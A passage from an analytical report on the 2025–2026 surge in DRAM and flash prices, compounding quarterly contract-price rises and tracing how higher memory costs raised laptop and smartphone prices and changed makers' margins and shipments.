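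The second-quarter forecast of 58–63% was probably about right. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* attributes the revenue increase to contract prices and describes shipment growth as modest. Tom's Hardware's *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* puts the quarter's price rises at roughly 60%.

Forecasts for the third quarter differed more. In early July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) put the price increase at 13–18%, and Counterpoint Research's *Memory Price Tracker July 2026* (2026) put it at 15–20%. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%. Revenue then rose by 24.5%. Counterpoint estimated that shipments grew by about 4%, so the average price must have risen by about 20%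 (1.245 ÷ 1.04 = 1.197). This average includes HBM and combines figures from two research firms, but it suggests that the suppliers' 30% was a negotiating position and that TrendForce's range was slightly low.

When contract prices rise, a chipmaker's average selling price does not immediately rise by the same amount. In the fourth quarter of 2025, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50%, but Samsung's average selling price rose by about 40%, SK hynix's by around 25% and Micron's by 17%, according to TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026). Micron had agreed lower prices because it negotiated earlier than its Korean rivals. SK hynix sold more HBM, whose contract prices moved less.

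### PC, phone and server memory

Prices for PC, phone and server memory rose at different speeds. These are TrendForce's forecasts of the change from the previous quarter:

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC DRAM | over 100% | a rise, no figure | low to moderate |
| Phone DRAM | about 90% | LPDDR4X at least 70–75%, LPDDR5X 78–83% | under 10% |
| Server DRAM | about 90% | a rise, no figure | 13–18% |

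PC memory had the largest forecast price rise in the first quarter of 2026, but server memory also became much more expensive. Counterpoint found that the contract price of a 64-gigabyte server module rose from $450 in the previous quarter to over $900 in the first, according to GamesBeat's *Memory chip prices soar up to 90% in Q1 2026* (2026).

Phone memory prices rose faster than the market in the second quarter, partly because chipmakers used "catch-up pricing" to narrow the gaps between their products. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26* (2026) gives the figure for LPDDR4X, and *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026), a blog's summary of TrendForce's findings, gives the one for the newer LPDDR5X. If the first-quarter forecast of a rise of about 90% was also right, LPDDR4X cost 3.2 to 3.3 times as much in the second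 quarter as at the end of 2025.

The increase also depended on the supplier. Samsung wanted to raise phone-memory prices sharply in a single step, while SK hynix's early quotes suggested smaller, more gradual increases. Two phone companies buying the same type of memory could therefore have paid quite different prices that spring.

By the third quarter, phone brands were cutting production plans and resisting further price increases. TrendForce's *3Q26 Memory Price Forecast* projected a single-digit percentage rise in the contract prices they pay for memory, while server DRAM prices kept rising at a double-digit rate.

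### From quarterly rises to a fivefold increase

Quarterly percentages have to be multiplied, because each rise applies to a price that the previous one has already raised. The four rises between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 give a range:

- Low: 1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 = 5.0
- High: 1.50 × 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 = 5.7

Conventional DRAM therefore cost large buyers about 5.0 to 5.7 times as much as a year earlier. This range comes from compounding the percentage increases; adding them would give only slightly more than three times.

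The result agrees with what Ellie Wang of TrendForce told AFP, and it shows that AFP's phrase "up around five to six times" meant five to six times the old price, not six to seven times. Wang's estimate and the quarterly figures come from the same firm, so neither independently confirms the other. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* separately reports a similar rise in the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, or 5.5 times as much.

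Chip prices rose by a smaller percentage in summer 2026 than in late 2025, when the surge took off, but by a larger amount in dollars. If a chip cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025, the next quarter's rise of 45–50% added $45 to $50. By the second quarter of 2026 the same chip cost $442 to $484, so that summer's rise of 13–18% added another $57 to $87.

### Price and volume

Counterpoint's figures support its view that price drove the boom in DRAM revenue, but the two growth rates TechRadar compared cover different periods. The 369% rise in revenue is year on year, while the 4% rise in shipments is quarter on quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026).

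Over the quarter, higher prices accounted for more than four-fifths of revenue growth. Over the year, if shipments grew by 20%, the rate Micron had forecast for the industry in 2026, the average price rose to 3.9 times its earlier level (4.69 ÷ 1.2). Even if shipments grew by 50%, the average price more than tripled.

That average is below the 5.0 to 5.7 times for conventional DRAM because it includes HBM, whose revenue only about doubled. DDR revenue rose to six times its earlier level and LPDDR revenue to nearly five times, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). HBM's share of the DRAM market therefore fell during an AI boom. If DDR prices rose in line with TrendForce's contract figures, the volume of DDR sold grew by 5% to 20%.

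TrendForce's totals support Counterpoint's, with quarterly revenue rising from $41.4 billion to $192.6 billion in a year, an increase of 365%. Annual growth had already peaked by then. It was 260% in the first quarter, and Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* reports 385% for the second.

The comparison is cleaner for flash because Counterpoint gives revenue and shipments for the same twelve months. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reported that revenue rose around 400% and shipments rose 14%, so the average price was about 4.4 times its level a year earlier. But by the summer, makers of USB drives and camera cards were buying little flash because they couldn't pass all of the extra cost on to customers.

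### The pause in spring 2026

Contract prices did not dip in spring 2026, when some people took a dip in other prices for the end of the shortage. TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by more than half that quarter, and chipmakers' revenue suggests they did. Rojas (2026), in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*, counts October's contract price for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip as the nineteenth monthly record in a row. If that count is right, the price had risen every month since April 2025.

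In August, industry observers said prices in Shenzhen's wholesale market had risen relatively modestly over the previous six months, according to TrendForce's *Germany DDR5 Prices Near 5X YoY in August* (2026). Contract prices rose at close to record speed during much of that time. The most likely explanation is that traders had raised their prices far above contract prices during the winter, then kept them roughly steady while contract prices caught up.

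The shortage could continue through a pause like that in spot or shop prices, because little DRAM passes through the spot market and the companies that buy most of the rest were still agreeing to pay more. Module makers that bought under contract also faced higher costs, which were likely to push up shop prices later even if those had stopped rising for a while.

### How price caps move the increases elsewhere

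American cloud providers' long-term agreements limited how much they paid for memory. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) therefore forecast that, from the third quarter, most of the rise in server DRAM prices would come from customers without an agreement and from extra memory that customers with an agreement bought outside it.

Suppose price increases are capped at 5% for half of all purchases, measured by value. If the average contract price rises by 15%, the price of the other half must rise by 25%, because the average of 5 and 25 is 15. The 5% is invented, but TrendForce estimated that price ceilings covered nearly half of the volume bought, according to Evertiq. A published average increase can therefore be well below the increase for buyers without a cap.

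Caps can also make the uncapped price rise further. When memory becomes more expensive, buyers normally order less, which brings demand back into line with supply. A customer with a capped price has less reason to cut orders, so buyers without a cap have to make most of the cuts, and their price has to rise until they do.

The cloud providers still faced some of the higher prices. After signing their agreements, the North American companies ordered server modules beyond the agreed quantities. TrendForce names these extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter, so the companies best protected against price increases were also raising the price of memory outside their agreements.

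Some of this memory wasn't going straight into servers because a shortage of CPUs had slowed server assembly. DRAM had been piling up at American cloud providers during the second quarter, but they kept buying because they expected server memory to be scarce in 2027. Many also switched from 96- or 128-gigabyte modules to 32- or 64-gigabyte ones, which held down costs and better matched the number of CPUs they could get.

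TrendForce's analysis of the caps covers server memory, so the buyers most directly exposed were smaller cloud companies and server manufacturers. Laptop and phone makers were affected less directly. They needed memory from the same factories, but many were already paying close to the most they could afford, so chipmakers could raise prices only so far before these customers built fewer devices. This is probably why TrendForce expected phone memory prices to rise less than server memory prices in the third quarter, even though the server market had more price caps.

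### What happened in August

Contract trading had almost stopped when AFP's report appeared. At the end of July, PC makers and chipmakers had still not agreed on prices for a quarter that was already a month old, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2026* (2026). PC makers resisted steep increases because laptop shipments had fallen by double-digit percentages and they had slightly more memory in stock than before. Chipmakers had little unsold memory, so they could wait. They were also planning to supply far fewer chips to module makers. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that by 5 August the two sides had put off the talks until later in the month.

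Trading on the spot market was also quiet because buyers thought chips were too expensive and sellers wouldn't lower their prices. The average spot price of the most commonly traded DDR4 chip rose 0.67%, from $42.61 on 12 August to $42.90 on 18 August, according to TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026).

Retail prices, by contrast, were rising quickly. A German index of prices for DDR5 memory kits rose about 9% in a month, from 4.45 to 4.86 times its level in summer 2025. In Britain, even on a limited-time offer, Amazon was selling a 32-gigabyte Corsair kit for about four times the £99.99 it had cost a year before.

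Japanese shops raised their prices most for large kits. Between two surveys, the price of the cheapest pair of 64-gigabyte DDR5 sticks rose by ¥27,220 (about 10%) to ¥299,800, while some smaller kits became cheaper.

TrendForce's summary of these reports also includes a US price of about $350 for a 32-gigabyte kit that had cost $100 to $200 in October 2025. This price is probably not from August, because the accompanying text describes a surge "over the past three months", which would place it around January 2026.

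Prices rose most sharply in Shenzhen's wholesale market. In one week in early August, the quoted price of an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip rose 13%, from $19.50 to $22. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 14% to $40, and a 24-gigabit one rose 14% to $48. Industry observers thought that the increases in chipmakers' long-term contract prices had spread to retail.

These movements are compatible because different events affected the markets at different times. PC makers were still negotiating for the third quarter, and those slow talks had little bearing on the chips already inside the sticks in shops. Module makers had bought many of those chips during or after the price rises of the first and second quarters. When they learned that they would receive fewer chips in future, they and the shops they supplied had another reason to charge more for their existing stock.

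The spot market can be quiet even when supply isn't plentiful. In August, sellers preferred to hold on to their chips because they expected prices to keep rising, while buyers refused to pay more. With so few deals, the average spot price moved by only a few cents a day. That price was already high, at roughly 65% more than the September contract price of about $26 for the same size of DDR4 chip.

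### Different prices for the same chip

In August, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $22 in one price series and nearly $43 in another. TrendForce lists the chip as "1Gx8", which means about a billion addresses with eight bits at each, or eight gigabits in all. The two quotations are therefore for chips of the same capacity, and Shenzhen's listing gives the same speed. Converting prices to dollars per gigabit makes them easier to compare with those of other chips:

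| Price | Date (2026) | Chip | Price per chip | Price per gigabit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce spot average | 18 August | 8Gb DDR4 | $42.90 | $5.36 |
| Shenzhen wholesale | early August | 8Gb DDR4 | $22 | $2.75 |
| PC contract | September | 8Gb DDR4 | about $26 | about $3.25 |
| Shenzhen wholesale | early August | 16Gb DDR5 | $40 | $2.50 |
| Contract | September | 16Gb DDR5 | $48 | $3.00 |
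| Counterpoint average | third quarter | all DRAM | not applicable | $1.90 |

The September price for DDR4 is a calculation from October's $27.50, which TechRadar describes as 5.8% higher than the month before.

Differences in quality probably explain much of the gap between the Shenzhen price and TrendForce's spot average. Chips of the same capacity and nominal speed can come from different makers and pass different levels of testing, and a downgraded chip sells for less. TrendForce noted that original chips from the big manufacturers were scarce in July and that PC makers were turning to lower-specification ones to save money. Neither price is published with enough detail to confirm this explanation, so it is safest to compare each series only with its own past. Comparing Shenzhen's $19.50 in July with TrendForce's $42.90 in August would suggest that the price had doubled in a few weeks,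 when one series had risen by 13% and the other by less than 1%.

DDR4 cost more per gigabit than the newer DDR5 in both Shenzhen and the contract market, because Taiwanese manufacturers couldn't yet replace the DDR4 output that the largest chipmakers were giving up.

Counterpoint's average is lower than the other prices, partly because it includes memory sold to cloud providers under price caps. A small module maker probably could not have bought chips at that price.

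At Shenzhen's August prices, the chips for a 16-gigabyte stick would have cost $320 for DDR5 or $352 for DDR4. Ken Tam was charging HK$1,500 (about US$190) for a stick in Hong Kong, less than the chips in a replacement would have cost at those prices.

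## How dearer memory raised laptop prices

By summer 2026, large buyers were paying five to six times as much for conventional DRAM as a year earlier. Laptop prices rose far less, because memory is only one of a laptop's costs. The bill of materials is the total cost of the parts in one machine. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that buyers pay through higher prices.

### A laptop that sold for $900

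TrendForce's *Improved CPU Supply Narrows 2026 Global Notebook Shipment Decline to 9.4%* (2026), published in early September, examines a mainstream laptop with a list price of $900 in the first quarter of 2025, when memory supply was still stable. The processor (CPU), DRAM and SSD made up about 45% of its bill of materials at that time, and 68% by the third quarter of 2026.

The cost of the processor, DRAM and SSD rose by much more than their share of the bill, which grew by about half, because their higher prices also raised the total. Suppose the original parts cost $100 altogether, with $45 going to those three and $55 to the screen, battery, case and everything else. If everything else still cost $55 in the third quarter of 2026, when it made up 32% of the bill, the whole bill came to $172 (55 ÷ 0.32), a rise of 72%. The processor, DRAM and SSD accounted for $117 of that, or 2.6 times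 as much as before.

TrendForce's own estimate is slightly higher, with a maker having to charge about 80% more for a comparable laptop to keep the same gross margin. This implies that the cost also rose by about 80%, because the percentage margin stays the same only if price and cost rise at the same rate. Rounding in the 45% and 68% figures can explain at most half of the difference between 72% and 80%. The two results would agree if the screen, battery and other parts also became about 5% more expensive.

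### How much of the increase was memory

The 68% includes processors, which also became more expensive in 2026. TrendForce's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026), from March, uses the same $900 laptop but separates memory from processors. DRAM and the SSD normally made up about 15% of the bill, which leaves 30% for the processor. TrendForce expected memory's share to pass 30% in the first quarter of 2026. If makers and shops kept their margins, memory alone could raise the laptop's price by more than 30%, and memory and processors together by nearly 40%. Memory therefore accounted for at least three-quarters of the price increase projected in March.

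The same split for the third quarter depends on how much processor prices had risen by then. In the first months of 2026, Intel raised the prices of some entry-level and older laptop processors by more than 15%, and it planned further increases for better ones in the second quarter. The table shows the split under three assumptions about processor prices, in dollars per $100 of the original bill.

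| Assumed rise in processor cost | Processor | DRAM and SSD | DRAM and SSD compared with early 2025 | Memory's share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $34.50 | $82 | 5.5 times | 94% |
| 30% | $39 | $78 | 5.2 times | 88% |
| 50% | $45 | $72 | 4.8 times | 79% |

Memory dominates in every row. The multiples are also close to the rise in chip prices. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose to 5.0 to 5.7 times their level a year earlier, and the average price of flash rose to about 4.4 times. The match is only approximate because the benchmark starts two quarters earlier than those series.

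AI was also partly responsible for higher processor prices, though most of its effect on laptop prices came through memory. TrendForce found that chip factories were giving priority to high-performance computing products on their most advanced production and packaging lines, which left less capacity for cheap laptop processors. Laptop brands turned to Intel's rival AMD, and then some of AMD's entry-level processors also began to run short. By September, TrendForce judged that supply had improved markedly, but processor prices were still rising.

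### Keeping the dollars or keeping the percentage

TrendForce gives shares of the bill, not dollar amounts, so suppose for illustration the parts of the $900 laptop originally cost $600. The remaining $300 covered assembly, transport, warranty repairs, salaries, the shop's cut and any profit. A 72% increase raises the cost of the parts to $1,032, which is more than the laptop's original price.

| | Early 2025 | Price unchanged | Same margin in dollars | Same margin in per cent |
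|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | $600 | $1,032 | $1,032 | $1,032 |
| Price | $900 | $900 | $1,332 | $1,548 |
| Left after parts | $300 | −$132 | $300 | $516 |
| Left after parts, as a share of the price | 33% | −15% | 23% | 33% |
| Price rise | | 0% | 48% | 72% |

Each extra dollar of cost raises a laptop's price by $1 if the maker keeps its margin fixed in dollars, but by $1.50 if it keeps its margin fixed as a percentage. In the second case, the maker collects $516, up from $300.

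TrendForce's estimate of 80% is the price rise that would keep a laptop maker's margin the same as a percentage. On the same hypothetical $600, keeping the margin the same in dollars would take a rise of a little over 50%. A maker might want more than that because salaries and research cost about the same however many laptops it sells, so if sales fall, each laptop has to contribute more. Investors also watch margins as percentages, and a fall from 33% to 23% would look to them like a failing business even if each laptop earned as much as before.

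### Why laptop prices lagged behind chip prices

PC makers were still using memory they had bought earlier at lower prices. HP described this process in the most detail. When it reported results in November 2025, its chief executive at the time, Enrique Lores, expected the larger price increases and the main effect of the shortage to come in the second half of HP's financial year, from May to October 2026, according to CRN's *HP CEO Sees Memory Shortage, Higher Prices Hitting Next Fiscal Year*.

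In February 2026, on HP's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Karen Parkhill said that memory and storage had made up 15% to 18% of the cost of a PC's parts and would make up roughly 35% for the full year. If the cost of other parts stayed the same, memory and storage would cost about 2.5 to 3 times as much as before, raising the total cost of parts by 26% to 31%. HP's memory costs were about to double from one quarter to the next. Parkhill added that price increases "can take time to fully implement."

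HP had signed long-term agreements for all the memory it needed that year. When an analyst asked whether the agreements fixed the price as well as the quantity, Ketan Patel, who runs the PC business, said only that they protected HP's supply. HP was forecasting that its costs would double, so the agreements evidently did not protect it from most of the price increase.

HP's results for the next two quarters show how the higher costs affected PC prices. HP (2026) reported in May that its PC revenue had risen 13% while shipments fell 7%. For the quarter to the end of July, revenue rose 18% and shipments fell 16%, according to CRN's *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On* (2026). Revenue per PC therefore rose about 22% in the earlier quarter and about 40% in the later one.

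| HP's PC business, change from a year earlier | Revenue | PCs shipped | Revenue per PC | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | +11% | +12% | −1% | 5.0% |
| February to April 2026 | +13% | −7% | +22% | 5.2% |
| May to July 2026 | +18% | −16% | +40% | 4.6% |

Contract prices for DRAM rose by nearly half in the last quarter of 2025, but HP's average revenue per PC that winter was slightly lower than a year earlier. HP was already raising some prices, but some large orders from schools pulled the average down. Six months later, its average revenue per PC was 40% higher.

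HP's prices did not rise by 40%. Its PC revenue also includes services and accessories, customers were buying more expensive models, and exchange rates contributed about three percentage points of the growth from February to April. But the timing is consistent with HP using up stock it had bought cheaply. In May, on HP's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Parkhill credited part of the good result to "lower cost inventory on hand" and warned that this benefit was shrinking. She expected the PC margin to reach its low point between August and October. In August she still expected costs to rise, but more slowly.

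Like HP, other laptop brands had been buying parts early, and TrendForce found in September that this cheaper stock was still holding down retail prices. A brand that charged the full replacement cost at once, as some memory shops did, would have risked losing customers to a rival that still had cheap parts. As stocks ran out in one region after another, the prices of new laptops would increasingly reflect the current cost of parts. Laptop prices in August, when AFP visited the Wan Chai Computer Centre, probably did not yet include the full cost of memory that summer.

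### What the makers charged

Apple's increase was the clearest, because it raised prices without changing the products. *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in one week in late June, the price of a MacBook Pro rose from $1,699 on Monday to $1,999 on Thursday, or 17.7%. The MacBook Neo, a budget laptop launched in March, went from $599 to $699, or 16.7%. The percentages are similar even though the dollar increases differ by a factor of three, which would fit a company protecting its percentage margin. But a MacBook Pro also contains more memory than a Neo, so its costs had risen by more dollars, and two models aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

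Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, called the increases "unavoidable". Many customers asked why such a profitable company couldn't pay for the memory itself. Srikanth Jagabathula, who studies pricing at New York University, defended Apple in *NYU Stern pricing expert* (Jagabathula, 2026). He argued that companies normally compete for a limited number of customers, but in this shortage they had a limited number of chips. If Apple can't get enough memory to meet laptop demand at the old price, keeping that price only leaves some buyers without a laptop. A higher price reduces demand to what Apple can make.

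This explains well why prices rise in a shortage, but it doesn't show that Apple had to raise its prices. Jagabathula accepts that Apple could have absorbed some of the cost through a lower profit margin, and he gives no figures for how short of memory Apple was.

Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus had all raised prices or reduced the memory in their products before Apple acted, according to Oreskovic. Lenovo, the world's largest PC maker, had raised its PC prices twice in 2026 by mid-August, as reported in The Standard's *Lenovos shares surge 20pc after posting more than doubled adjusted net profit* (2026). In Lenovo's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Yang Yuanqing said the company could adjust its prices quickly when costs rose because it ran everything from design and manufacturing to sales.

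The Standard also reported price increases of 10% to 30% at Dell, Hewlett Packard and Super Micro. This range may not apply to laptops, because Super Micro makes servers and "Hewlett Packard" could mean Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which also sells servers and is separate from the laptop maker HP.

Smaller makers were still raising prices in the autumn. In late September Schenker, the German company behind the XMG brand of gaming laptops, announced price increases and said that DDR5 memory modules for laptops cost six times as much as a year earlier. *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026) reports that Schenker also said other components were getting more expensive and expected the shortage to last through 2027. The sixfold increase in Schenker's memory costs is slightly above the average for contract DRAM, as one would expect for a small buyer. TrendForce had found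 that the biggest laptop brands also got steadier supply and better terms for Intel's processors.

The research firm IDC expected the average selling price of PCs across the whole market to rise by 18.3% in 2026, according to a forecast Jagabathula quoted in July. By September, IDC expected a 20% rise, followed by smaller increases in 2027, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026).

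IDC's 20% and TrendForce's 80% measure different things. IDC's figure is an average for 2026, including the winter months when makers had plenty of cheap memory. TrendForce's is the increase a maker would have needed at third-quarter part prices to keep its percentage margin on one mid-priced laptop with unchanged specifications. Actual increases could be smaller because memory is a smaller share of the cost of many expensive laptops, and makers could accept lower percentage margins or put less memory in. The 20% is the better guide to what people paid in 2026, while the 80% indicates how much pressure to raise prices remained if memory prices didn't fall.

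### Less memory for the same money

A laptop maker can also keep the price the same but give the buyer less, for example by selling a $900 model with 8 gigabytes of RAM when the previous year's had 16. HP told investors in February that it would introduce "low memory configurations" and offer other "decontenting options", which means leaving out features or using cheaper parts.

Fitting less memory and storage can save a maker a lot when memory is so expensive. In the earlier example, with processors up 30%, the DRAM and SSD in the $900 laptop went from $90 to about $468. If the maker halved the capacity of both, and their cost fell in proportion, the parts bill would drop by $234, from $1,032 to $798. The maker could then keep its $300 margin by charging $1,098, which is 22% more than the original price, compared with 48% more for the unchanged laptop. A buyer who compared only the prices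 would see less than half of the increase for a laptop with the original memory and storage.

This matters most for laptops with soldered memory. One with memory slots at least lets the owner put off the cost until prices fall.

Makers sometimes dropped the best version of a product instead. On the day Apple raised its prices, Microsoft announced that it would raise the prices of its Xbox consoles by $100 to $150 and stop selling the version with 2 terabytes of storage.

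Cuts in specifications hold the average selling price down, but makers' shift away from cheap laptops raises it, even if no model becomes more expensive. Suppose a maker sells 50 laptops at $600 and 50 at $1,200, for an average of $900. If the next year it sells only 30 of the cheaper ones and still sells 50 of the others, at the same prices, the average rises about 8%, to $975.

This shift happened in 2026. TechSpot reported that makers put more of the scarce memory into premium machines, whose prices could better absorb the cost. Many of these were "AI PCs", which can run some AI software on the machine itself and tend to have more memory. They grew from 25% of HP's PC shipments in mid-2025 to 44% in the quarter to April 2026. IDC's 20% therefore combines price increases with a change in what people bought, and the price of an identical laptop may have risen by more or less than that.

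### PC shipments

PC shipments are the machines that makers send to shops and other customers, and research firms' totals differ. IDC found that worldwide shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 4.9% lower than a year earlier, while Counterpoint found a fall of 2%. *The memory crisis just broke PC sales' growth streak* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the 2% fall was the first after nine quarters of growth, and that only one Windows brand shipped more PCs than it had a year earlier.

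The Standard gives Counterpoint's worldwide total for the quarter as 16.6 million PCs, which must be a mistake because it is far too small. The figure would fit Lenovo alone. Counterpoint gave Lenovo a 25.6% share, so if the 16.6 million PCs were Lenovo's, the worldwide total was about 65 million.

The decline was modest partly because people bought early to avoid higher prices. HP estimated that early buying added 2% to 3% to its business PC revenue between February and April. Those purchases then reduced sales in the summer and autumn.

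The third quarter was much worse. On 9 October, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* (Hale, 2026) reported a 20% fall over twelve months. If that figure is from neither IDC nor Counterpoint, a different counting method could explain part of the difference from the second quarter. But a steep fall is credible whichever firm counted, because HP's shipments fell 16% between May and July, with consumer PCs down 19% and business PCs down 14%, according to SiliconANGLE's *HP beats on earnings and revenue*. In August HP was planning for a fall in the high teens over the second half of the year.

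TrendForce, which counts only laptops, expected a smaller fall of 9.4% for 2026 as a whole. It expected makers to ship 53% of the year's laptops in the first half, which is unusual because the busy season is normally in the second half. Luca Rossi, who heads Lenovo's devices business, expected the PC market to shrink by about 15% in the six months from October.

Higher prices put off some buyers, but makers also chose to build fewer PCs. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said on 1 September that the company had noticed the PC market weakening earlier in the year and had directed more of its memory to servers and storage, where it had more orders than it could fill. Asked what was in short supply, he answered "DRAM, DRAM, DRAM followed by NAND, NAND, NAND." Companies like Dell, which sell both laptops and data-centre equipment, face the same choice as the chipmakers about which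 to supply, and in 2026 they often gave data centres priority.

### Higher profits on fewer machines

The largest makers maintained their earnings even though they shipped fewer PCs. Between February and April, HP's operating profit from PCs rose 30% although it shipped 7% fewer, so it earned about 40% more per machine. It had raised prices while it still had memory bought at lower prices in stock.

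HP's gains then stopped growing. Futurum Research's *HP Q3 FY 2026* (2026) reports that HP's PC margin fell to 4.6% in the quarter to July, from 5.4% a year earlier, and attributes the fall to higher parts costs and staff bonuses. But PC profit was almost unchanged, at about $541 million (4.6% of $11.77 billion in revenue), compared with about $539 million (5.4% of roughly $10 billion) a year earlier. HP made that profit from 16% fewer PCs, so profit per machine was about 20% higher, much as in the dollar-margin column of the earlier table. Refunds of American tariffs also raised HP's earnings that quarter, and some of that money may be included in the PC profit.

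Lenovo's devices business kept its operating margin at 7.1% from April to June 2026, while its revenue and operating profit both rose 27%, according to Lenovo's *FY2026/27 First Quarter Results Announcement* (2026). IDC's figures imply that Lenovo shipped about 3% fewer PCs than a year earlier, because its share of the market rose by only half a percentage point while the market shrank by 4.9%. The devices business also sells phones and tablets, so not all the extra profit came from PCs. Rossi credited the steady margin to cheaper designs, more expensive models, accessories, Lenovo's purchasing scale and stronger "pricing power".

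Dell did best of the three. Dell (2026) reported that PC revenue rose 20% to $15 billion in the quarter through about the end of July, with an operating margin of 7.6%, or an operating profit of about $1.14 billion. A year earlier, its PC business made $803 million on revenue of $12.5 billion, according to Constellation Research, a margin of 6.4%. Operating profit rose by about 42%. Dell did not say how many PCs it shipped.

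Dell credited "pricing discipline", but Clarke said the biggest improvement came from overheads, which had grown more slowly than revenue. Higher prices can make overheads a smaller share of revenue even without a larger mark-up. If a laptop's price and parts cost both rise by a fifth while office and research costs stay the same, a larger share of the price is left as profit. Dell's higher margin doesn't prove that it raised prices faster than its parts costs rose.

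The three companies were also better placed than most PC makers to cope with dearer memory. They are among the industry's largest memory buyers, they sell heavily to businesses, and HP had built up stocks before the steepest price increases. A company like Schenker lacked their bargaining power. Even Dell expected its PC margin to fall to about 6% in the following quarter, as it balanced profit against demand and market share.

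## How dearer memory raised smartphone prices

Phone makers had fewer ways than laptop makers to limit the effect of higher memory prices. Phone owners can't add RAM later, so brands can't sell a basic version for buyers to upgrade themselves. Many phones also sell for far less than any laptop. In 2025 the industry shipped 173 million phones priced below $100, and makers earned so little on each that they could absorb almost none of the extra cost.

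In 2026 most phones became more expensive and many of the cheapest ones disappeared. As with laptops, both changes raised the average price.

### Why the increase hit cheap phones hardest

Counterpoint Research takes phones apart and estimates what each component costs. Its *Reshuffling the BoM* (July 2026) compares typical phones in the second quarter of 2026 with similar models a year earlier. The memory sizes and price tiers in the table come from Counterpoint's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (March 2026). The wholesale price is what a phone maker charges shops and distributors.

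| Phone | Wholesale price | RAM and storage | Rise in parts cost | Memory's share of parts cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-end | under $200 | 6 GB, 128 GB | 70% | 43% in the first quarter |
| Mid-range | $400–600 | 8 GB, 256 GB | 52% | 40% |
| Premium | over $800 | 16 GB, 512 GB | nearly 50% | 41%, as projected in March |

Memory starts out as a larger share of a cheap phone's cost than of a premium phone's. The premium phone has 2.7 times as much RAM as the low-end one and four times as much storage, both of faster types, but its screen, cameras and processor are also far more expensive. A maker can fit a cheap phone with a plain screen and a slow processor, but the phone still needs several gigabytes of RAM to run current apps.

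Memory cost phone makers nearly four times as much in the second quarter as a year earlier, according to IDC's release *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026). The next table applies a fourfold rise to two imaginary phones.

| | Cheap phone | Premium phone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, before | $23 | $75 |
| All parts, before | $100 | $500 |
| Memory, after | $92 | $300 |
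| All parts, after | $169 | $725 |
| Rise in parts cost | 69% | 45% |
| Price, before | $150 | $1,000 |
| Price rise that covers the extra cost | 46% | 22.5% |

The cost of parts rises by $225 for the premium phone and $69 for the cheap one. But the premium phone's maker had $500 left after paying for parts, so it could absorb the whole increase and keep $275. The cheap phone's maker had only $50 left, which still had to cover assembly, transport and the shop's cut. If it keeps the price at $150, it loses $19 on every phone before paying those other costs.

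In March, Counterpoint expected retail prices to rise by about $30 for low-end phones and by $150 to $200 for some flagships. A $30 rise would cover less than half of the extra cost of the cheap phone in the example. After that forecast, phone memory prices rose by more than 80% in the second quarter.

The 43% in the first table was therefore soon out of date. The low-end phone's parts cost 25% more in the first quarter than in the previous one, so parts that had cost $100 now cost $125, including about $54 for memory. A further 80% rise in memory prices brings the memory to $97 and all the parts to $168, so memory makes up 58% of the total. Popal and colleagues put the share higher, at over 65% "at the low end", which may include phones even cheaper than Counterpoint's.

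Memory also explains most of the increase in the mid-range. If a phone's parts originally cost $100, they cost $152 a year later, and memory made up 40% of that, or $61. Wccftech's *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone’s BOM* reports TrendForce's estimate that memory historically made up 10% to 15% of a phone's parts cost. If memory started at $15, it became about four times as expensive, which IDC's analysts also found. It then accounts for $46 of the $52 increase, and the other parts became about 7% more expensive.

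In Counterpoint's example of a premium phone, DRAM overtook the main processor as the most expensive part. That phone has 16 gigabytes of RAM, more than many premium phones, so DRAM may not be the most expensive part in all of them.

Phone makers economized on other parts to offset the higher cost of memory. Counterpoint found fewer mid-range phones with better processors and cameras, and expected new screen and camera technology to reach flagships more slowly. At the low end, brands repackaged older models or went back to 4G phones, which are cheaper to build than 5G ones. A buyer could therefore pay more for a phone that was worse in some respects than the previous year's.

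### How much the price of a typical phone rose

On 26 August, IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026) forecast that the average selling price of a smartphone would reach $581 in 2026, up 27.6% from the year before. IDC expected shipments to fall by 16.7%, the steepest annual fall on record, but the industry's revenue to rise by 6.3% to $613 billion.

The 27.6% overstates how much more people paid for the same phone. Here is a maker that raises all its prices by exactly 10% and also stops making most of its cheapest phones:

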